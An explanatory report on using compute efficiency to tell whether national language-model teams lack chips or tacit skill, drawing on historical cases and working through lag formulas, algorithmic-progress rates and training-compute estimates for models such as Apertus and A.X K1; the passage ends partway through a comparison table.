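# Compute efficiency of national language models as a measure of tacit know-how

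## What is being measured, and why anyone wants to measure it

Many governments now help build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A national model is one that a team builds with significant state money, on state computers, or under a state mandate. These models usually score below the leading American and Chinese ones. This may be because the team had too few chips, or because it had enough but used them less effectively than a more experienced team would have.

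Compute efficiency is one way to tell these apart. It is a model's benchmark performance for the amount of computation used to train it, relative to other models. If two teams use the same amount of computation in the same year and one produces a much better model, a shortage of chips cannot be the reason. The reason could be better data, a different mix of languages, help from somebody else's model, or practical skill that people learn on the job and never write down.

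### Tokens, parameters, compute and benchmarks

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next piece of a text, called a token. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) equates a token roughly with a word. The function's adjustable numbers are its parameters. In training, computers run tokens through the model in batches and change the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with the number of tokens and the number of parameters used on each token. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, such as mathematics problems or multiple-choice exam questions, with a scoring rule.

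A.X K1, a South Korean model, gives a sense of the size of national language models. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built it for a programme of the country's science ministry. According to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, the consortium trained it on about 10 trillion tokens. Training took roughly 73 days, at first on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later on 1,536.

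### Tacit and codified knowledge

The idea that people can have a skill without being able to state it goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing* that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist keeps her balance without knowing how she does it, and may even hold a wrong theory of it. A medical student who has learned the symptoms of a disease from a textbook cannot use them until he has practised at the bedside. Teachers do pass such skills on, but Polanyi argued that instruction succeeds only as far as the pupil's own effort fills in what the teacher left unsaid. He allowed that the unsaid part can shrink over time, since motion studies can identify some of the movements that make up a skill.

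Tacit know-how is practical skill that people learn by doing or from skilled people, and that papers, code and manuals do not fully capture. Codified methods, by contrast, are techniques written down well enough for an outsider to follow, such as a published training recipe.

The best-known evidence that this matters in laboratories comes from the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory announced it in early 1970, and other laboratories tried to build their own. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how seven British laboratories did this, and interviewed people at the North American laboratories from which the technique had come. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory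 with a working laser, or had hired somebody from one. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a successful device, could not get it to work and gave up.

Collins described the usual mistake in a Physics Today interview, *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the lead to the top electrode too long and its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) too high, so the laser would not fire. Anyone who had seen a working model would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Often the experts could not have warned builders because they themselves did not know which details mattered. One source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined to fine tolerances. A British team found this impossible,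 while an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail and had no trouble.

The laser is an unusually clean case because the equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, so money was no great obstacle, and because a laser either works or does not. Training a language model is expensive and its success comes in degrees, so any comparison of skill has to allow for spending first. Some of the omissions in the laser literature were deliberate, a complication that also applies to AI. Scientists told Collins about articles that looked complete but left something out. A laboratory could write down a trick it was withholding but could not readily do the same with tacit skill, and a rival whose copy fails may be unable to tell which of the two is missing. Collins did not claim that building a laser from published articles alone was impossible in principle. One later article was detailed enough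 to list manufacturers' part numbers, but the laboratory following it still began by telephoning the authors.

Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel because they too require both skill and a scarce material. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined them using histories of the national programmes and interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Soviet designers set out to copy the first American bomb from a detailed description supplied by the spy Klaus Fuchs, but they still took four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, and they helped to compile a working manual from memory. None of them knew how to make a crucible that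 would hold molten plutonium, and the British bomb took five years. Iraq later bought furnaces, presses and weapons-relevant software abroad, but a lack of skilled staff still held it back.

MacKenzie and Spinardi ruled out using such durations to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes x years to design a bomb". Nearly every country had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a weapon, and the record shows only how long the two took together. National language models are usually ranked by how many months they trail the leaders, which has the same weakness because those months include any time spent waiting for chips.

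The one exception was Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, which comes close to the comparison that compute efficiency is meant to provide. Livermore could draw on the national stock of material, so a shortage cannot explain its early failures. Its first two tests, in 1953, were fizzles, and it had no success until 1955. Its record is still not a pure test of skill, because Livermore had chosen to try new designs rather than copy Los Alamos. A team with ample resources can do badly because it is inexperienced or because it attempted something harder.

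Other evidence suggests that tacit skill matters less. MacKenzie and Spinardi conceded that the bomb-builders might have lacked only written knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, though they thought the historical evidence was against this. Four countries are known to have gone from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb after the United States, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had. How much tacit skill matters seems to depend on the task, so findings about lasers or bombs may not hold for language models.

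### What unwritten skill could mean in model training

In model training, tacit know-how probably lies mostly in decisions that engineers make by judgement. One is the data mixture, the shares of web text, code, books and mathematics in the training set. A published recipe may list the shares that suited one team's data, but a team whose web text is dirtier or in another language has to find its own.

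Another tacit skill is diagnosing unstable training runs. Partway through training, the model's prediction error may suddenly jump. Someone then has to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier saved copy, skip some data, change a setting or look for a faulty chip, while a thousand or more chips stand idle or do useless work. Teams also test ideas on small models, because they can afford few full-size runs. Some improvements in small models vanish in large ones, and an experienced researcher may have a sense of which small-model results to trust.

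A bad decision in any of these wastes compute or gives a worse model for the same compute, so this kind of skill should show up in compute efficiency. But the examples are only plausible candidates, because no interview study like Collins's supports them. Engineers may also turn more and more of this judgement into written procedures and software, as one would expect from Polanyi's remark on motion studies.

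### How many national models there are, and which ones count

CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) lists government-backed projects outside the United States and China. A project qualifies if it is explicitly tied to national strategic interests and receives material public investment in computing, models or data. Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index, broke down its January 2026 figures in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. The index then listed 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language models. Of the 40 language models whose developers disclosed how they were built, 17 were built from scratch, 19 were built on an existing model whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download, and 4 used both approaches. By June the index had grown to 185 projects, about a third of which involved models. CNAS then counted 21 projects training from scratch, more than double the number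 at the end of 2024.

Whether a project counts as a state project depends partly on the definition. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines "government" to include state-backed research bodies and private firms over which the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. The choice of definition matters for cases like A.X K1, for which SK Telecom bought the chips itself while the state supplied grants and the mandate.

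The measure suits only models trained from scratch. A team that starts from someone else's model can, as Lu and colleagues put it, "inherit the general capabilities" of that model, which came from the original developer's compute. Suppose a team adds training worth 1 per cent of the original compute and the score barely moves. Counting only the team's own compute would make it look a hundred times as efficient as the original developer, while counting all the compute would mostly measure the original developer's efficiency. Singapore's SEA-LION project has built both kinds of model. The team trained its first models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 980 billion tokens, as Chavez recounted in 2024. For the second version, it trained Meta's Llama 3 further on Southeast Asian languages, so only the first version could enter the comparison.

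This leaves a sample of at most about twenty projects, which is probably unrepresentative. CNAS (2026) reports that most countries consider building a competitive model from scratch unrealistic. Those that try are likely to have more money, more chips or more experienced people, so their efficiency may overstate what other countries could achieve.

### The proposal

The proposal is to compare each national model trained from scratch with what other developers achieved at about the same date with the same training compute. Any shortfall that remains after correcting for known distortions, such as language mix, would count as evidence that the team lacks tacit know-how.

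Knowing whether national teams most lack chips, skill or written methods would help forecast how quickly advanced AI spreads. Governments are mostly buying hardware. Infrastructure makes up 59 per cent of the projects in the index, and CNAS counted more new infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024. If chips are the constraint, stronger models should follow soon after the new machines start up, and export controls on chips should delay them. If skill is the constraint, the machines will produce disappointing results until the teams gain experience or hire people who have it, and forecasters should watch where experienced staff go. A lack of written methods would be the easiest to fix, because teams can download methods published abroad.

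No published work seems to state this proposal outright or carry it out for national models, though its parts exist. The closest work is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), a statistical study of whether some developers get more from their compute than others. It controls for the amount of compute and the period of release, and expresses each developer's efficiency as a multiple of compute, called a compute factor. It estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times.

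The study takes such differences as clear evidence that developers have a "secret sauce". That is a broader idea than tacit know-how, because it includes secrets that can be written down. The size of the differences is also a reason for caution. Microsoft's factor is about 26 times DeepSeek's, but its engineers are unlikely to be 26 times as skilled. There is weak evidence that developers of smaller models score higher, which would have little to do with skill, but the estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant.

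*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* also finds that models from the same developer differ a good deal in compute efficiency, perhaps because of experiments or specialisation. An analyst can average over a dozen releases from one company, but when a national team has trained only one large model, a poor result may reflect that training run more than the team's skill.

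## Why a lag in months mixes compute with skill

A national model's calendar lag is the time between a leading model reaching a benchmark score and the national model reaching it. Anyone can calculate it from release dates and scores, without knowing how a team trained its model. But as with the bomb programmes, the lag does not separate the effect of skill from that of supplies, in this case compute.

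### How the published lags are worked out

Many recent lags use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale for models that have taken different benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, maintains it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method, which gives every model a capability and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

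score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent, and the slope sets how fast the score climbs as models improve. All these numbers were fitted together to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit doesn't use release dates or training compute, so researchers can compare the results with both without circular reasoning. The units are arbitrary. On Epoch's public version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150.

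A single number doesn't show which tasks a model is unusually good or bad at. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the fit predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A national team that put its effort into something the benchmarks barely test would get little credit for it.

Epoch AI converts scores into months by taking the best Chinese model available on each day and finding the last day when the best American model was no more than one point ahead of that score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones and found an average lag of four months. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons overlap heavily.

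The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule, under which an open model counts as having caught up with an earlier leader unless the leader is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap over the same period was 8 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate an 8-point gap would be a lag of about seven months.

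A lag in months is hard to measure partly because models come out one at a time, and a follower seldom exactly matches an earlier leader's score. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that an analyst can measure the lag from the next leader above the follower, which understates it, from the next leader below, which overstates it, or from a line fitted through all the leaders. Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, scored 157.3. Its lag is 4.4 months measured from the next leader above, 5.3 from the one below, and about 5.1 from Epoch's fitted line.

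All these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones, perhaps because developers tune their models to tests they can see. The leading companies also withhold some of their best models, so the frontier may be further ahead than the index shows.

Few national models are on the index. Epoch AI's September 2026 data include no Swiss or Korean model, but they include the Falcon models from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. In a version of the index that goes back to 2021, Epoch gives Falcon-180B, released in September 2023, a score of 111, with an uncertainty range of 95 to 120. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had passed 111 in March 2022, so Falcon was nearly 18 months behind. Falcon 2 11B followed in May 2024 and scored 108, which puts it at least 28 months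 behind. The lag presumably grew because the new model was smaller, with 11 billion parameters instead of 180 billion, and not because the institute's engineers had become less skilled in eight months.

In October 2025, Microsoft used its own index to rank countries by how far their models lagged the frontier. KMJournal reported that China's DeepSeek was 5.3 months behind, South Korea's EXAONE 4.0 slightly more, France's Mistral 7 months and the United Kingdom's entry, Gemma 3 27B, 7.7 months. Gemma comes from Google DeepMind, a leading laboratory. In March 2025 the company released both Gemma 3 27B, which scores 131 on Epoch's index, and its flagship Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores 145. The 14-point gap equals a year of frontier progress, even though the same company released both models in the same month, so a lag of this size need not mean any lack of skill.

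### What a lag contains

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for how well the team used it. Write it as E = C × A, where C is the number of operations and A the efficiency relative to some baseline. Assume that a model's score depends only on E, and that the leader's E grows by a steady factor each year. A follower's lag is then the time the leader needed to get from the follower's present E to its own:

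lag in years = [log(C leader / C follower) + log(A leader / A follower)] / (yearly growth of log C + yearly growth of log A)

Suppose the leader's compute grows by a factor of 4 each year and its efficiency by a factor of 3, so its effective compute grows by a factor of 12. An equally skilled team with a thirtieth of the leader's compute lags by log 30 / log 12 = 1.37 years, or about 16 months. A team with the same compute as the leader but a thirtieth of the efficiency lags by the same amount, as does a team that falls short by a factor of about 5.5 in both compute and efficiency.

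The amount of compute a team used determines which case applies. Under the same assumptions, a team that is 16 months behind and used a tenth of the leader's compute is a third as efficient as the leader. If it used a hundredth, it is more than three times as efficient.

Differences this large occur between models released close together. In July 2025, xAI in the US released Grok 4 and Alibaba in China released a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters. Their scores were about 147 and 145, which put Grok 4 roughly level with the best models of that spring and Qwen3 about three months behind. Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 100 times as much training compute, although it labels the Grok figure speculative. On these figures, Qwen3 was far more compute-efficient despite its lag.

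The formula can also reveal a surprisingly short lag. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. At the growth rates above, having a tenth of the compute should by itself put a company about 11 months behind. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, was less than five months behind the frontier. Taken literally, the formula implies that Zhipu is about four times as efficient as the leaders. But a company's spending also pays for experiments and for serving customers, so the difference in compute for a single training run may be much smaller. Zhipu may also have learned from the leaders' models.

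A lag also depends on the leader's pace, which has nothing to do with the follower. If the leader's effective compute grew sixfold a year instead of twelvefold, the same thirtyfold shortfall would be a lag of 23 months instead of 16. Epoch estimates that the frontier sped up in April 2024 from about 8 points a year on its index to about 15. Just before DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, the best Chinese model on the index trailed the best American one by about 10 points, a lag of 14 months. In early 2026, a gap of 8 points between open and closed models was a lag of only four to six months. Most of the apparent catching up came from the faster pace at the frontier.

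### Why the release date matters

Teams usually train their models at different times, so dividing one model's compute by another's is not enough to compare their skill. A team training in 2026 can read about architectures, data filters and training settings that a team in 2024 had to discover for itself, and it can often download the code. It should therefore need less compute to reach the same score, even if its people have no special skill.

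If a national team reaches a leader's score a year later with the same amount of compute, it is as efficient as the leader was a year earlier. But if the compute needed for a fixed score falls threefold each year, a typical team would by then need only a third as much, so the national team is a third as efficient as its typical contemporary. Without an adjustment for this decline, the national team and the leader would look equally efficient.

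The correction requires a rate of algorithmic progress, which is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score. The term is slightly misleading because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better data and training techniques as well as better algorithms. Researchers disagree widely about the rate.

### Estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year

The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. It covers pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, for models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, close to a threefold fall each year. Ho concluded that these gains had still contributed less to better performance over the decade than the growth in compute.

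The work behind the ECI gives a faster rate. Ho and colleagues assume that capability = k × log(compute) + b, where k is how much a model gains from more compute when the training recipe stays the same, and b is the quality of the recipe. They estimated k at 0.168, the average across three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used one recipe at several sizes within each generation. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6.

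That answer is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4 times a year, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and 20 times a year. The full range is 1 (no progress) to 50. The authors distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also tried following the models with the best recipes instead of those with the best scores, and got 9 times a year, with a range from 3 to 40. They had left out distilled models, which are trained on a stronger model's outputs, because the compute used for the stronger model is not counted.

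A still higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on a different index, it lists the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them to get a yearly rate. The median rate across levels was 16 times a year, and a weighted average was 57.

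One critic objected that the result depended on two models that used compute inefficiently, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. If the first developer to reach a score uses far more compute than necessary, every later developer looks efficient by comparison. When the author repeated the analysis without the two models, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still considered the method unreliable, because the rates for individual score levels ranged from a factor of about 2 to 30,000 a year. The author's overall estimate for the following year was 20, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure would be between 2 and 200.

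There are better reasons to think the catch-up rate is too high for judging skill. Later developers tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Newer models also reason at length before answering, which raises their scores with compute that isn't counted as training compute. And a line through record-holders tracks the most compute-efficient team at each date, so even a competent team would normally fall short of it.

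### What the rates count

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who admits he has never trained a language model, argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that people quote similar rates for different things. Epoch estimates a halving every eight months, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guesses about 4 times a year. A third estimate, that algorithms improve about 3 times a year, is actually about the cost of running models, and Byrnes attributes that improvement mostly to distillation into smaller models.

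Byrnes thinks the core learning algorithm has improved much more slowly. He sets aside two large steps, the adoption of the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) in 2017–18 and a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data. He estimates that all other improvements to the algorithm since 2018 add up to less than a factor of 10, or about 30 per cent a year. He counts data separately, including text written by paid experts or generated by stronger models. He does the same with engineering that makes a particular set of chips run faster, because those gains have a ceiling.

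His example is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 at about a six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests, without having measured them, rough factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. If he is roughly right, a national team that follows the best published recipe but has poor data will look inefficient even if it ran the training well.

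His objection to the eight-month figure relies on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines the sources of an estimated total gain of about 22,000 times. In a summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the researchers report that most of the gain came from innovations that help more as compute grows. The other innovations they tested together contributed less than a factor of 10.

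Byrnes illustrates the consequence with a hypothetical case. Suppose the Transformer beats the older design by some factor in a small model, and by ten times that factor in a very large one. A developer switches to it in 2018 and only adds compute until 2025. Under Epoch's method, those years would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although the algorithm didn't change after 2018. Ho has since largely accepted this point about his own method. Byrnes also suspects that Amodei's figure involves double counting. If a company buys more chips, finds that they run less efficiently together and then fixes the problem, it may record the fix as algorithmic progress, although the fix only gives it the full benefit of the chips it bought.

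The formula for the lag treats compute and efficiency as separate, which makes it less reliable if some published methods help only in very large training runs. A national team with a thirtieth of the compute would then get less out of those methods however well it applied them, and some of its apparent inefficiency would be due to a shortage of compute. A fair comparison would use models trained with similar amounts of compute at around the same time.

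### A model released a year late

Choosing a different rate can reverse how a team is judged. Suppose a leading laboratory reaches a score with 10²⁵ FLOP, and a national team reaches it a year later with 10²⁴, a tenth as much. The table shows how much compute a contemporary would have needed at each rate, and how the national team compares.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Contemporary's compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | National team's efficiency |
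|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Core algorithms only, from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 7.7 | 7.7 times better |
| 3 times | The 2024 historical estimate | 3.3 | 3.3 times better |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 1.7 | 1.7 times better |
| 16 times | Median catch-up rate from MIRI | 0.6 | 1.6 times worse |
| 60 times | Average catch-up rate from MIRI | 0.17 | 6 times worse |

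The break-even rate is tenfold a year, well within Ho and colleagues' range. The same model could therefore count as evidence of unusual skill or of a serious lack of it, depending on the rate used. The lowest rate excludes improvements in data that were open to everyone, so using it is too generous to the team. Using the highest is too harsh, because it means judging the team against a record that others may have set with the help of a stronger model's outputs.

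Comparing models closer in time reduces the problem. Over a full year, the rates of 3 and 60 give corrections that differ by a factor of 20, but over three months the corrections are 1.3 and 2.8, which differ by a factor of about two. Such close matches are scarce for national models, though, because few developers train at the same scale in the same quarter and disclose their compute. The alternative is to estimate the common rate from many models at once. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* does this with 809 models and finds a 7.5-fold gain that all developers shared.

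## Counting training compute from what projects disclose

To calculate compute efficiency, an analyst needs to know how much compute was used to train each model. Few teams publish this in a comparable form, so the analyst usually has to estimate it, either from the sizes of the model and its training set or from the chips used and how long they ran. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database of models, explains both methods and favors the first, because the second usually involves guessing how much of the chips' capacity was used.

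### From parameters and tokens

When a language model reads a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. That makes two operations per parameter for each token. In training, the computer then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. This gives a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

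If a team uses the same text twice, its tokens count twice.

In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a pair of models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team trained the larger one on 15 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 7 per cent higher. The team calculated this figure with a short script that adds up the operations in each part of the model.

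The difference comes from attention, the step in which the model compares each token with others in the same passage. The rule leaves out this computation, which depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. With passages of 4,096 tokens, the script's formulas give about 0.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for attention. Apertus can handle passages up to 16 times as long, and at that length attention would roughly double the total compute per token. The rule is therefore accurate for most training but too low for any phase that uses very long passages.

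In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count toward training compute, because the rest are not used on a given token. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) gives 33 billion active parameters and about 10 trillion tokens, which comes to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 519 billion parameters would give 3.1 × 10²⁵, nearly 16 times as much, and make the model look far less efficient than it is.

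### From chips and hours

The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It is well below 100 per cent because chips spend time waiting for data from their own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI puts the typical range for large runs at 30 to 50 per cent. Its example is ImageGPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that needed about 2,500 days on a single Nvidia V100 chip. The V100 has a peak speed of 125 teraFLOP (trillion operations) per second. At an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, the training compute is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

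For Apertus 70B the number of operations is already known, so the method can be run in reverse to find the utilisation. The main run took about 6 million GPU-hours. Nvidia rates the chips at a peak of about 989 teraFLOP per second for the 16-bit arithmetic standard in training, so at full speed they would have done 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. They did 6.74 × 10²⁴, which makes the utilisation about 32 per cent. The team's speed measurement gives a similar figure. With 4,096 chips running, each processed 723 tokens a second, or about 325 teraFLOP per second, which is 33 per cent of the peak.

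However, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the 6 million hours are an underestimate, because they leave out failures, downtime, the loading of weights and slow running early on. The team thinks that repeating the run, now that the system works, would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, which implies a utilisation of only 21 per cent. At the measured speed and without interruptions, the run would take 59 days, so the team expects to lose about a third of the time even on a debugged system.

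An outsider who knew only the 90 days and the 4,096 chips, and assumed 40 per cent utilisation, would estimate 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice the true figure.

The compute figure for A.X K1 has a related problem, because it was planned rather than measured. SK Telecom gives a budget of 2.55 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than a quarter above the result of the parameter rule. The company calculated it from 1,024 chips, 75 days and an assumed speed of 384 teraFLOP per second per chip, which it based on figures published by DeepSeek. The actual run was about two days shorter but gained 512 chips partway through. Depending on when they were added, the run used between 1.8 and 2.7 million chip-hours. The parameter rule then implies a utilisation of 21 to 31 per cent, compared with the 39 per cent assumed in the budget. True utilisation was probably a little higher than the rule implies, since the rule omits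 the computation used for attention.

The choice of method also affects which skills the measure picks up. Keeping thousands of chips busy is a skill, and probably a partly tacit one. The Swiss engineers had to track down a fault in the chips' driver software and a mismatch between networking components before their speeds became stable. Under the parameter rule, this skill has no effect on measured efficiency, because idle time doesn't change the number of operations. It does affect an estimate from chip-hours, but misleadingly. If the analyst assumes 40 per cent utilisation and the team achieved 20, the estimate includes twice as many operations as took place, and poor management of the chips looks like a poor training method. It is better to count the operations and report utilisation separately.

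### Different ways of counting

Even a published figure can be off by a factor of two. In 2026, members of the Apertus project released smaller versions of the model. *LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (Panferov, Melikidze and colleagues, 2026) lists the training compute of the original 8-billion-parameter model as 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The rule gives 6 × 8 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice as much.

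They seem to have counted each multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. This is reasonable, because chips usually perform the two together, but chip makers count them as two when they state peak speeds, and so does Epoch AI. The table's figures for the other models fit this explanation. For Qwen3-0.6B, a small Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, the table lists 6.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is 3 × parameters × tokens rather than 6 × parameters × tokens.

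Comparisons within the table are still sound because it treats every model the same way. Comparing its figures with figures from elsewhere would be misleading, and would make Apertus 8B look twice as efficient as it is. If the compute needed for a fixed score falls threefold each year, a factor of two equals about seven and a half months of progress.

Peak speeds cause similar confusion because recent Nvidia chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same run can have two utilisation figures. The Swiss team tried 8-bit arithmetic partway through training its 8-billion-parameter model, and each chip went from 6,960 to 8,790 tokens a second. Measured against the 16-bit peak, utilisation rose from about 34 to 43 per cent, but the faster speed is only about 21 per cent of the 8-bit peak.

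In *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South*, Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues (2025) estimated how many chips Brazil or Mexico would need for a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They assumed that an Nvidia H100 reaches 55.2 per cent of an 8-bit peak of 2,000 teraFLOP per second, or about 1,100 teraFLOP per second. The Swiss model Apertus was trained at less than a third of that speed per chip, on chips of the same generation. Their formula gives about 350 chips for a 90-day run, but at Apertus's speed a country would need more than 1,200. A government that planned on the lower number might later blame its engineers for a delay caused by the assumed chip speed.

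The parameter count is a smaller source of discrepancy. A model stores a list of numbers for every token in its vocabulary, and looking them up takes almost no arithmetic. Panferov and colleagues therefore give Apertus 8B two sizes, 9.1 billion parameters for storage and 8.1 billion for compute. The difference is about 12 per cent, and it is larger for very small models because the vocabulary accounts for more of their parameters.

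### What the headline figure leaves out

A published compute figure normally covers only the final, successful training run. It leaves out several other kinds of compute, some of which can be larger than the run itself.

Failed runs are one of them. The Swiss team tried 8-bit arithmetic for 300 billion tokens, but went back to 16-bit after the model's prediction error rose. The abandoned stretch used about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute for that model. The loss was small, but the team was unusual in describing it, and others may have lost much more.

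Experiments come before the final run and often go unrecorded. The Swiss team tested its design on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters and repeated part of the training of OLMo 2, an American open model. SK Telecom did a dry run with a 20-billion-parameter version of its design. At the leading companies, experiments use much more compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's but more for its development as a whole. One reason is that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to grow from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

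Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes, usually comes after pre-training and so isn't in the token count. This once mattered little, because most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for everything afterwards. In late 2024, developers began using reinforcement learning to produce models that reason at length. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer match a model's performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. By one estimate, developers could increase the compute for this stage tenfold every four months, a pace Epoch did not expect to last much more than a year. For a recent reasoning model, the parameter rule may miss a large part of the training compute.

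Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, also takes compute to produce. SK Telecom used its own and other developers' models to rewrite web pages, compose chains of reasoning and explain technical topics. Generating text takes fairly little compute, because each token requires two operations per parameter, compared with six in training. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP to write a trillion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the compute for A.X K1. Training the model that does the writing takes much more compute.

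The same is true of the teacher model in distillation, and here the amounts are known. Panferov and colleagues used Apertus 8B to teach their smaller models. By their count, the 4-billion-parameter model took 2.0 × 10²² FLOP to train. Running the teacher over the training text took another 1.4 × 10²², though the smaller models shared that compute. Training the teacher itself had taken 3.7 × 10²³. The total for the 4-billion-parameter model is therefore 2, 3.4 or about 40 × 10²² FLOP, depending on what is included, a twentyfold range. Distillation and synthetic data can both pass on abilities that another developer used compute to produce, but the amount of compute saved varies.

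The leading developers almost certainly leave out a larger proportion of their compute than others do. This distorts comparisons, which would be unaffected if every developer left out the same proportion. A company that tries hundreds of small variations before a large run gets a better final run, but the headline figure excludes the compute used in those trials. A national team with enough compute for only a few experiments will look less efficient by comparison because it was short of compute, even though compute efficiency is meant to take such shortages into account.

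### What national projects disclose

The table compares the Swiss and Korean models and EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model from a European consortium, with two from leading American companies. Compute is in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Published compute figure | Compute by the parameter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion (reported) | 15 trillion (reported) | 6.74 (reported) | 6.3 (derived) |
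| Apertus 8B (Switzerland) | 8 billion (reported) | 15 trillion (reported) | 0.37 (reported, apparently at half the usual count) | 0.72 (derived) |
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion (reported) | about 10 trillion (reported) | 2.55 (reported, as a budget) | 2.0 (derived) |
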